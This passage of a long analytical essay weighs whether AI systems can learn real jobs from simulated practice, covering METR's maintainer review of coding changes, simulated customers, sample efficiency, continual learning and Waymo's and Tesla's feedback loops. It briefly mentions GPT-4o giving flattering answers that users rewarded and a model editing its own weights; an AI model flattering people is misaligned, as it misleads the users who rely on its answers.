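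Reviewers disagree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

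The difference matters for forecasts. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though METR warns that the benchmark is poorly suited to such estimates.

METR's results don't establish Reed's conclusion that a company can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the rate at which maintainers accept the work. Acceptance rates rose along with the scores. METR found only weak evidence that they rose more slowly, and that evidence disappeared when it looked only at the models that had been the best of their time. METR also doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, because they had only one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, couldn't respond to comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was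 the newest model in the study, and METR notes that later ones might do better.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from open-source projects often check for one particular solution, so they may fail others that are just as good. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but its sample was small and not random.

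The study is also some evidence against Reed, because four maintainers were enough to discover how misleading the test was. A company could pay for a few hundred such reviews, use them to correct its grader, and then go back to training on millions of simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for customer service, using simulated customers for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers each field.

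Zhou and colleagues' own results are better evidence for Reed because they come from outside programming. The people playing customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can also be wrong, for example if they don't notice that the agent has booked the wrong fare. But if the automatic check and the customer differ this often about a simple return or flight change, a laboratory has reason to distrust simulated tests of more complicated tasks.

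Checking against reality works well when results come quickly and often. A company can ask a maintainer about a code change the same day, but a presidential election happens every four years. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger for tasks like his presidential example than for programming, where his evidence comes from.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

Reed's second argument would apply even to a laboratory with perfect judgement. He calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that a central planner couldn't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that prices allow them to act on it without any one person knowing it all. (Reed adds that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.)

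Reed goes further, arguing that for several tasks the data doesn't exist until buyers, voters or rivals respond to something new, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce it. By contrast, the scattered knowledge Hayek described already exists in the heads of people such as shopkeepers and engineers, and a company could collect some of it by asking them.

The argument doesn't apply to all work. Undiscovered preferences don't affect whether a tax return is correct, which depends on the receipts and the law, or whether a translation is accurate, which depends on the original text. Other tasks depend on unknown facts about nature, such as whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease. A company needs an experiment to find that out, but not a market. Reed's example of designing drones for Ukraine depends only partly on such facts. Designers learn something about physics when a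 prototype crashes, but a drone's value in the war also depends on how the other side responds.

That leaves tasks such as pricing a new product, raising money or winning an election. A good model of people might help with these, because people's reactions are partly predictable. Opinion polls, for example, usually give a fair idea of an election's result. Simulated people also don't have to match real ones exactly to be useful for practice. Roboticists vary the friction and weights in their simulations so that a robot can cope with an unfamiliar real floor, and a company could vary its simulated investors for the same reason. This would fail if real investors were unlike any of the simulated ones, which the experience with simulated customers suggests could easily happen.

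Reed compares the problem to playing Twilight Imperium, a multiplayer board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning alone with strategy guides, and his plan is useless by about the fifth minute. The example shows that planning alone is poor preparation, but Reed hadn't practised against anyone, real or simulated. Someone who had played a thousand games would presumably do better, even without being able to predict the next one, because good players quickly find out what their opponents want. Whether an AI could learn to do that inside a data centre depends partly on learning methods, not just on simulation.

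Reed quotes Herbie Bradley objecting to the treatment of an AI company as "a black box separate from the world". According to Reed, Bradley also argues that the work itself may change in response to AI. For example, employers might stop relying on cover letters because applicants now use AI to write them. A model trained on last year's records would then have practised a task that no longer matters. A simulation would need new records from time to time, and how often would depend on the job.

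Davidson told Transformer that AI could learn mostly from digital environments, and people who share his view think a small sample of human-made tasks might be enough to check the result. Sceptics say this is circular, because models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those situations.

Suh and colleagues' experiment shows a way around part of the problem. Their simulated user learned from records, so nobody had to understand people well enough to describe them. This works only where records exist. Millions of chatbot conversations have been logged, but there are very few records of meetings in which a founder persuades an investor. Expert knowledge can be scarce too. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI companies, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire and that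 rushing the work would "just produce slop".

### Which tasks can be simulated?

The table sorts tasks from easiest to hardest to simulate. The ratings in the first, second and fourth rows are based on experiments, and the others mostly on argument.

| What the result depends on | Example | What limits the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules with an undisputed winner | Chess | Nothing important, since the simulated game is the real one |
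| A check that a program can run | Fixing a bug, solving an equation | Tests miss faults that an experienced person would notice |
| Facts on record, which an expert has to judge | Preparing a tax return, reviewing a contract | Experts have to write the grading standard and check that it works |
| Cooperation with an ordinary person | Customer service, helping someone write | Simulated people are too easy to deal with unless they learn from records of real ones |
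| Unknown facts about the physical world | Finding a drug, designing a drone | Someone has to run the experiment |
| How buyers, voters or rivals respond | Raising a Series B, winning an election | Records are few, results are slow, and people may react to the AI itself |

Most jobs involve more than one kind of task. A company developing a drug has to write software, read the existing research, run trials, and persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. Simulated practice could make an AI excellent at writing the software long before it was good at persuading doctors.

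## Could automated researchers invent a way to learn from little real data?

An AI that learned to persuade doctors as quickly as a new sales representative does would need only a modest number of real visits, and hardly any simulated doctors. Davidson's main reply to the sceptics relies on AI learning this efficiently. Today's models need far more examples than people do, but in his Forethought essay he expects AIs to become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then invent a method that can learn a job from as little experience as a person needs, or less. He expects companies to automate the economy with methods like this rather than today's. Such a method could also learn from messy records, as people do. Companies would still have to collect real data, but much less of it.

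### Networks and learning algorithms

Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly between fields, so that a network trained on chess can't play Go. But a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill, often works in fields its designers didn't have in mind. He gives three examples, which differ in how well they support the inference from digital tasks to real jobs.

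| Example | Developed for | Also worked for | Did it cross from digital to physical tasks? | Did it need little data in the new field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's method | Board games | Other board games | No | No |
| The Transformer network design | Text | Images, sound, robot control | Yes, in robot control | No |
| The human brain | Hunting on the savanna | Reading, physics, medicine, office work | No, it went the other way | Yes |

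AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with the same algorithm, which shows that one algorithm can master several similar tasks. But the algorithm relies on exact rules to look ahead, so its success is little evidence about work whose rules nobody can write down.

The Transformer is a better example because it did carry over to the physical world, but it still needs a lot of data there. Davidson's argument requires an algorithm to stay efficient in a new field, not just to learn it eventually.

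The brain is the only one of the three that learns from little data. Davidson finds it striking that evolution produced a brain capable of abstract mathematics without selecting for that ability. But the brain evolved in the physical and social world and people later applied it to symbols, whereas Davidson's method would have to learn from symbols first and then be applied to the physical and social world. It also isn't surprising that human brains can learn modern jobs, since people designed those jobs and a job that no person could learn wouldn't exist. A new learning algorithm wouldn't have that advantage.

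The examples make it likely that a good learning algorithm would work outside the field where AIs developed it, but none of them shows that an algorithm that is efficient on digital tasks stays efficient on real ones. Davidson's better argument is that AI companies, unlike evolution, would be aiming for this kind of transfer and could measure it.

### Four routes to learning from less data

Davidson doesn't predict which method would succeed. He describes four approaches and expects some combination of them to work.

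One approach is to improve the algorithms that train a network from random weights. Humans show that efficient learning is possible, and a software intelligence explosion would fit many years of progress into one. But Davidson is unsure that this approach would match how efficiently people learn, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason for doubt. It argues, as Reed does, that most measured software progress may come from better data, which can reduce the computing power needed for training even if the network learns no more from each page. It adds that much of the gain may come from a few changes that work better with more computing power.

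Davidson is more confident about in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does. It is still less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. He thinks closing these gaps would require "neuralese", in which a model keeps its notes as internal numerical representations instead of words, and perhaps changes to network design as large as the introduction of the Transformer.

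In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he calls in-context learning an in-between case. The weights would act as the learning algorithm, and the temporary values the network computes as it reads would hold the new skill. This weakens his main argument, because the learning algorithm would be a trained network, and he agrees that trained networks transfer badly. A model that was good at learning from programming sessions might be much worse at learning from sales calls.

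*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark published in October, measures how well current agents build on their own experience. More than 50 professionals helped write its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task has five assignments, called levels, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. Later levels use tools, files, preferences and strategies from earlier ones. The agents' weights stay fixed, but their software can store memories and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, cleared 47.67% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, cleared 33.17% of levels. Across 17 combinations of model and software, giving agents feedback on a failed submission and one chance to revise it raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

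These scores don't show how much the agents learned. Suppose an agent learned nothing from one level to the next and had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached. It would complete all five levels in

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of tasks, and clear on average

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46%

of all levels. That is very close to what the best system did. If later levels are harder, a steady pass rate could still hide some learning. A fairer test would compare agents that had worked through the earlier levels with agents that started later and received only the necessary files. The benchmark allows tests that begin at any level, so somebody could run this comparison.

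The third approach is synthetic data. Davidson measures efficiency by how much real data an AI needs to learn a job, so an AI that could generate a lot of practice from a few real records would count as efficient. One method he mentions is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it gives when it has extra help. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with inserted hints, which seems to work in much the same way.

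Cowsik and Dolev took synthetic data to its extreme with their two networks, a program writer and a learner. The researchers first considered rewarding the program writer for output that was hard to predict. But random bytes are hard to predict and teach nothing, so they instead rewarded output that would push the learner further in the direction in which its weights had recently been moving. They then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA that it had never seen. Its average error followed the formula

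L(C) = E + A/C^α

where C is the computing power, E is the error that remains however much computing power they use, and A and α are constants. The values of α were comparable to those for models trained directly on natural data, so the part of the error that computing power can remove shrank about as quickly. That doesn't mean the error was as low. When the researchers drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of letting the writer adapt, progress was much slower.

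This is good evidence that practice generated entirely by computer can teach a model patterns that also occur in the real world. It is weaker evidence that such practice can teach a model to do a job, which is very different from predicting the next byte of a recording.

Davidson's last approach is to search for new paradigms by having many AIs explore different ideas at once, in case the present kind of deep learning can't become efficient enough. Transformer, the news publication, says AI will probably need new paradigms to become sample-efficient.

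The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights without training. It received practice math problems with graded answers and could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains can't be added together. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

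In a related experiment, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so small a change may mean that the model already had much of the ability and the edit made it easier to use. Neither experiment measured how many examples a model needs to learn something new. The Rio Times found no independent replication of the November paper, so this approach has the least evidence.

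### When there is no data to learn from

Reed claims that better efficiency achieves nothing where the relevant data don't exist. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could master every kind of work before it is deployed, but it doesn't refute Davidson, who expects companies to collect data on particular jobs afterwards. A new employee also starts without data on how the firm works.

The more efficiently an AI learns, the less data a company must collect. Suppose a firm holds ten sales negotiations a week and lets an AI follow all of them. Collecting enough examples would take about 190 years for a learning method that needs 100,000, but ten weeks for one that needs 100. So better efficiency could matter most where data are scarce, provided that some data exist and the AI is allowed to see them.

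Learning efficiently within one task doesn't help much with events that hardly ever happen. Presidential candidates, for example, can't run in a hundred presidential elections to learn how to win one. Successful candidates rely on experience from smaller campaigns and from dealing with people generally, and an AI would need to transfer skills in the same way.

Reed also thinks the record of purely algorithmic innovations is fairly weak, especially for those that bring gains without more chips. That should lower confidence that a solution is near. But companies have been able to buy more chips and data, so they have had less reason to look for methods that don't need more of either.

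### Choosing a learning method inside a data centre

Reed's other objection is harder to answer. He doesn't see how automated researchers who had invented two methods for learning on the job could tell which is better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He adds that evolution had such a set.

Davidson and Reed use evolution to support opposite conclusions. Davidson describes the brain as a device for hunting that turned out to work for string theory, which suggests that narrow practice can produce a general learner. Reed thinks evolution succeeded because the problems were varied. Besides hunting, early humans made tools, raised children, formed alliances and argued with each other, so the brain is weaker evidence for learning from narrow practice than Davidson's description suggests.

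His practical answer is a test with three steps, which he sets out in the Forethought essay:

1. AIs develop a sample-efficient learning method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics.
2. They check whether it also learns quickly on very different digital tasks and on a few real ones.
3. They revise the method and repeat both steps until it transfers well.

For the second step, he suggests general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government IT systems. He thinks a method that copes with the large differences between these will probably cope with one further change, to real work. AIs could also design virtual tasks that resemble real ones, using the internet, paid experts and information from companies that already use AI.

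This answers much of Reed's objection, because comparing learning methods is easier than judging how well someone would do as president. A researcher can choose a skill that has a reliable score, avoid using it while developing the methods, and count how many examples each method needs to reach a given standard. She doesn't need a reliable score for every job to do this.

The main weakness is that most digital tasks let a learner restart from the same position, see the result quickly and fail without consequences. A method could come to depend on these conveniences without anyone noticing, pass every digital test, and then do badly at sales or medicine. In those jobs, the result may arrive months later and have several possible causes, and a disappointed customer may not come back. Researchers could deliberately remove the conveniences, for example by allowing only one attempt or delaying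 the score, but they would first have to identify the ones that matter.

The few real tasks would therefore have to catch what the digital tests missed, and a few may not be enough. A method that fails at one in five kinds of real job would still pass five randomly chosen trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 trials, that chance falls to about 1%. The AIs would also need new real tasks in each round, or they would gradually fit the method to the old ones. An AI company could take some from its own accounting, contract negotiations and hiring, but these are a small sample of the economy.

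Cowsik and Dolev ran into a small version of Reed's problem. Their artificial training gave them no obvious way to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They chose the settings that gave the lowest error on real web text and DNA, although neither network trained on those data. So Reed is right that they needed real data to judge by, but they used it only for checking, which is how Davidson expects companies to use real tasks at this stage.

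### Can inefficient learners solve inefficient learning?

Patel describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In June 2026 he asked whether AIs that learn less efficiently than people could do that, and left the answer for a later essay.

Automated researchers could in principle invent a way to learn from little real data, because researchers don't need to have an ability themselves to build it into a machine. Programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat grandmasters. A computer can also measure how many examples a method needs, so AIs could try many methods and keep the best ones.

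Davidson considers the objection that some parts of AI research have very little data, so AIs would need to learn as efficiently as humans just to do those parts. He answers in the Forethought newsletter that people would keep doing them for as long as they were involved in the research. Without people, AIs would manage through constant testing and very long thinking. He thinks this would slow them down seriously, but he expects their advantages elsewhere to make up for it.

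A reader who commented on the newsletter was less sure that progress could accelerate this way. The reader argued that good research depends on taste, and that as a field moves on, researchers have to update their taste from a small number of recent experiments. An explosion might therefore be difficult or impossible before AIs learn about as efficiently as people do. If the reader is right, Davidson's plan is circular, because it expects the explosion to produce the efficient learning that the explosion would need to get started.

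The answer depends on how much of AI research needs this kind of taste. If most progress comes from many small improvements with clear scores, as Greenblatt thinks, then inefficient learners could make much of it. Inventing a new learning method may be one of the exceptions. For example, Cowsik and Dolev chose their reward after trying several possibilities at small scale. AIs could do that too, but somebody first had to think the project was worth attempting.

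### Continual learning in late 2026

Researchers have been working on part of this problem for decades under the name of continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* describes it with a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system stores outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the new experience. U is the rule that turns experience into changes in θ, s or both, and n counts the updates. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a much better U.

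Most current agents change only s, not θ. The benchmark's researchers divide continual learning into five levels of independence and place products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at the lowest, where fixed rules decide what the agent stores and reuses. They also see signs of the next level, where the agent makes those decisions itself. Davidson's argument depends on reaching at least the level above that, where an agent adapts how it learns to an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure.

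Changing θ is harder because new training can overwrite what the network already knows. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, was first described in 1989. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. According to research cited in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a network trained with LoRA forgets less than one whose weights are all retrained, but it also learns less.

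Forgetting may be a smaller problem than researchers feared, at least when developers update a model's knowledge. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes continuing to pretrain six models on text from after their original data ended. In five of the six, accuracy also improved on questions about the earlier period. This is encouraging for keeping a model up to date, but the developers chose the text, and answering questions is different from learning a job by doing it.

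Google has tried new network designs. Titans runs a small memory network alongside a frozen main model and updates the small network's weights when the input differs sharply from that network's prediction. Nested Learning divides a network into fast layers, which change immediately, and slow layers, which protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard Transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro reach about a trillion.

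Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. People still had to supply neatly prepared data. He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. The benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings. Its lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

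Work from November 2026 comes closer to learning in use. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts how its surroundings will behave) that adjusts while a robot is planning. Even after millions of practice steps, a robot may meet different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. The method adapts to such differences instead of relying entirely on earlier training. This is a step from simulation towards reality, but it deals with changed conditions in a known kind of task, which is easier than learning a new occupation.

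*Learning through Discernment* describes a small language model that learns on the job from its user's feedback, and examines when that learning goes wrong. Such a model can run on the user's own device, so a company could use this method even where customers refuse to share their data. But the paper cites evidence that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and notes the known dangers of imperfect rewards and of training on a model's own output.

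Laboratories have made more confident claims than these results support. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers away.

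In late 2026, the public evidence did not yet support Douglas's prediction. The systems in *Continual Learning Exam* worked with fixed weights. In December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models firms use still need repeated guidance, like new employees. Devotion has an interest in this claim because it sells a remedy, a separate model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites its requests before they reach a general model such as Claude. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, blames the way companies design and deploy AI systems more than any fundamental limit of the networks.

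A laboratory may have a better method that it hasn't published. It might also hesitate to release one, because malicious users could teach bad behaviour to a model that updated its weights after every conversation, and tests done before the model's release might no longer apply.

### Is continual learning necessary?

In his early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that companies might not need it. Broad training gives a model more knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning lets it adapt to a particular job. He thought these two might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there. Lambert has also argued that larger systems would eventually become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method.

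Amodei gave programming as an example. He said Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could read the codebase. Patel replied that a codebase is a written memory of the work, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei answered that this only showed how much a model can learn by reading.

Amodei also said that a model can hold a million tokens in context, which would take a person days or weeks to read. At the rate Patel uses elsewhere, 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about nine weeks of full-time work, and six months is nearly three million. By that measure, a context window that could hold six months of work is not far beyond what companies already offer. But an agent's context also fills up with files, the results of its actions and its own reasoning, so it would run out much sooner.

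Models also have to make good use of the information in their context. Patel said that people notice models getting worse with very long contexts, and that maximum context lengths had not grown much in two years. Amodei attributed the decline to training models on shorter contexts than they later had to handle. He considers lengthening contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem, and thinks the main difficulty is storing enough information in the chips' memory.

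Patel asked Amodei when an AI could replace a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's taste and his audience's. Amodei guessed one to three years. He said the AI would look at earlier interviews, the history of edits and the public's reactions, and would ask Patel and his staff questions. In-context learning of this kind could remove the need for continual learning, because the AI's weights would not have to change. The AI would still need information from the workplace, such as Patel's files and his staff's answers.

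## How quickly could real-world feedback be gathered?

Patel could give an AI his files and let it question his staff this week. Few employers keep such complete records of how their people work, so an AI company would have to create them before its models could learn most jobs. Davidson has estimated how long that would take.

### Three hundred years of work in four months

In his Forethought essay, Davidson supposes that the whole world cooperates. For each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear video cameras on their heads while they work. After four months, the AI has

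1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

of experience to learn from, which Davidson rounds to 300. That is about eight working lives. He expects slower progress on skills that are specific to one role, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

The cost looks manageable. Davidson expects AI to learn thousands of jobs, and every thousand jobs would require a million people with cameras. If each of them earned an extra $1,000 a month for taking part, recording a thousand jobs would cost $4 billion. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. The estimate's weak points are its other assumptions:

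1. Workers, employers and everyone else on camera agree to the recording. A nurse's camera also films her patients.
2. The AI can learn from raw recordings, without experts to label them or divide them into tasks.
3. The skill is visible. A camera might show an engineer glancing at a graph and cancelling an experiment, but not what she noticed in the graph.
4. Four months is long enough to see how things turn out. A loan officer's recordings would end long before her borrowers repaid or defaulted.
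5. The AI already learns from a small amount of data about as well as a person does.

Davidson supports the fifth assumption by placing the recording after a software intelligence explosion that has produced an AI that learns efficiently. But that AI would still be watching other people work instead of doing the work itself. Experts rarely make a beginner's mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one. The AI could practise on simulated versions of the recorded tasks, but simulations of work that depends on other people would have the same faults as today's simulated customers.

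Reed described to Transformer a scenario in which every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera, describes the work aloud and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of this data just to begin, that the first round wouldn't work, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many small delays like these to add several years. For example, if each attempt took four months to record and another four to analyse, and the third attempt succeeded, the project would take two years.

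Transformer also reports that Peter McIntyre, the environment builder, doubts that recordings of experts at work have enough structure for current training methods, though he thinks this could eventually change. His doubts are therefore a weak objection to a plan that begins with better methods. Reed's objection is harder to avoid, because automated researchers could shorten the analysis between attempts but would still have to wait for people to do the work being recorded.

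### Rounds of feedback

When each round of learning depends on the result of the previous one, the total time is

T = n × (w + u)

where n is the number of rounds, w is the wait for an outcome, and u is the time it takes to update the model. The table gives the time for ten rounds. It leaves out u except in the top row, where the five hours include it.

| What the developer waits for | One round | Ten rounds |
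|---|---|---|
| Programmers' reactions to Cursor's coding agent | 5 hours | About 2 days |
| Quarterly business results | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| A new set of four-month recordings | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| Whether a new business survives its first three years | 3 years | 30 years |

Faster AI research shortens the time each update takes (u) but not the wait for real-world results (w). If an update took a month and its results took three months to arrive, ten rounds would take 40 months. Cutting the update to a day would reduce this to just over 30 months, and even faster research could save at most about ten more days.

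Running many copies of an AI produces more feedback in the same amount of time. A thousand copies selling to a thousand customers over a three-month quarter produce a thousand results, which makes the average much more reliable. The copies can save time only if they reduce the number of rounds of testing. Suppose a company has 1,024 possible sales strategies and each round rules out half of them. Finding the best one takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If 1,024 copies each try a different strategy, one round could be enough.

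Having copies of an AI test different sales strategies at the same time works only if the company can list the strategies in advance. Often nobody would have thought of the third strategy without seeing the second one fail. Luck can also decide a single sale, so each strategy would need many trials. And the copies may get in each other's way, since a hospital that got calls from a thousand sales agents would stop answering the phone.

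A company can also shorten the wait by using an early sign of success, such as the number of customers who ask for a second meeting. This makes each round of feedback faster, but the early sign can mislead, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4o, whose users liked flattering answers before they had seen the consequences. Some questions may have no early sign that anyone trusts. For example, Transformer suggests an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

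Ten rounds is an arbitrary number. A new manager doesn't need ten years of annual results to become competent, because she has learned from other jobs and from people who already know this one. An AI that learned as efficiently might need only two or three rounds, so waiting for quarterly results would delay it by less than a year. Davidson and the sceptics therefore disagree partly about the number of rounds (n), which a better learning method could reduce. But the sceptics' best examples are tasks where each round takes a long time (a large w).

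### Learning to drive

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a machine learning a physical job through use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, say this learning has been slow because of safety and because driving is hard to simulate. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how this causes delay, since developers have to wait for failures to happen and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan thinks a model can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers always having to write a rule for each one, but he expects that it will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

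In 2009, Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Other companies also worked on self-driving cars, but Uber gave up in 2020 and Lyft in 2021, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). It estimates that total spending on the technology was about $100 billion over the previous decade. When Second Thoughts published *Lab vs. Life*, Waymo still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow. Freeway rides began in 2025, 16 years after the project started.

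Waymo has since grown quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

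Waymo does most of its practice driving in simulation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, which suggests thousands of simulated miles for every real one. The company uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds, because the other cars in a replayed recording can't react when the Waymo car does something different. This allows reinforcement learning and lets Waymo rehearse events that a car might meet once in a million miles, such as a driver suddenly cutting across three lanes.

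Waymo uses data from the road to decide what its driving models should practice. It finds poor driving through rider complaints and an AI system called the Critic. Software labels the relevant recordings, Waymo retrains its models, and the new version must pass simulation tests and a safety review. Waymo's earlier post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the Critic also provides feedback for reinforcement learning.

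Waymo nevertheless says there is "no substitute" for miles without a human driver, because human supervisors and simulations may smooth over situations a car would have to handle alone. The company has an interest in this claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that strict standards favour the company with the longest record, and that better AI could still prove a faster route exists. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are trying to find one by using a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands.

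### Construction zones

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how long one round of physical feedback can take. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. The company stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It made corrections and returned the cars to the freeways. Then three of them drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and in early November another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show it had fixed the problem.

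That round took about six months and didn't succeed, and ten like it would take five years. Waymo also now gets less of the experience it needs, because it has suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Failures in safety-critical work often have this effect, since regulators respond to a dangerous mistake by restricting the real-world use that might have taught the system to avoid it.

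Waymo's wider record is better than these incidents suggest. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's analysis, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The cars seem to be improving at ordinary driving while remaining poor at some rare situations. The sceptics would predict this, since the cars have had plenty of practice at ordinary driving and little at rare situations. Waymo could have simulated any number of construction zones, but simulated practice evidently didn't make up for whatever was missing.

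### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has a different source of feedback in the customers who pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while the owner watches the road. In October 2026 the service had 1.74 million active subscriptions, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Few companies have so many people checking an AI's work every day.

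Driverless operation has still come slowly. In July 2025 Elon Musk promised that Tesla owners in some areas could use their cars without supervision by the end of that year. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that the target is now the second quarter of 2027, and only in areas where Tesla's Robotaxi service operates. The service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*). Tesla's safety report gives 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026 (TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* has the figures by city). Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles a week in October, according to Fred Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Electrek, 2026).

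Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that the main obstacles were still technical but might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). So permits weren't the only cause of Tesla's delay. Supervised data could be worth little, or the problem could be Tesla's sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and says that visibility was far better with all of them. Nobody has trained the same car on both kinds of data to separate the two explanations.

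### Learning to drive and proving it

Self-driving car companies spend some of their time on the road showing that their cars are safe, which no improvement in learning can avoid. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours. To show statistically that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. At Waymo's present rate of roughly 200 million miles a year, this would take 150 years. The paper uses the 30-billion-mile figure to argue for proving safety mathematically instead.

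Matching people is a much easier standard. By the same reckoning, a million hours is about 30 million miles, and Waymo passed that long ago. But the number of miles needed depends on how rare the failure is, not on the driver's skill. A car that had learned to drive perfectly from 20 hours of practice would still need those miles to convince a regulator who trusted only statistics. The same would be true of an AI surgeon or an AI that ran a power grid.

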